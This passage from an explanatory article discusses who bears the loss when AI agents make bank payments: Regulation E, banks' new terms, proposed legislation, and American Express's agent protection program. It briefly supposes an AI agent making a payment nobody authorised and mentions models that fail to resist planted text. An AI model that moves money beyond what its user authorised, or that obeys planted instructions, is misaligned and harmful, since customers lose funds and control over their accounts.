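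A regulator can welcome a bank's efforts to keep agents out and still object if the bank blames the customer when one gets in. An examination isn't a finding that the banks did anything wrong. The terms that deserve the most attention are those, like Citi's on leaked logins, that appear to claim more than federal law allows, because they can mislead customers about their rights even if no court would enforce them.

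New legislation could settle the cases that Regulation E leaves open. In a discussion published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, one speaker worried that the law is unclear when an agent makes a payment nobody authorised, and asked whether Congress should act. Lawmakers would have to decide who bears the loss among parties who can each prevent different losses. Customers decide which agent to trust and how much access it gets. Banks can delay an unusual transfer or ask for confirmation on a separate screen. The agent's maker controls how well the model resists planted text and how safely it stores passwords, yet neither Regulation E nor the banks' new terms makes it pay for a failure. Making customers bear every loss would give banks less reason to build better checks, while making banks bear every loss would give them a strong reason to keep blocking agents.

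American Express has chosen to take on some of the risk. It announced Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to transactions made by AI agents, and ACE, a system that lets agents pay with its cards (Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*). ACE is also meant to check that each transaction matches what the user intended.

A card company can offer this protection more easily than a bank can for transfers. It already has a procedure for recovering money from merchants, it can set limits on the card, and it earns fees when agents buy things. A bank earns no comparable income when an agent transfers money, and it may lose deposits to a competitor. The card company promises this protection only for purchases on its own cards, so it doesn't help someone whose agent sends $600 from a checking account.
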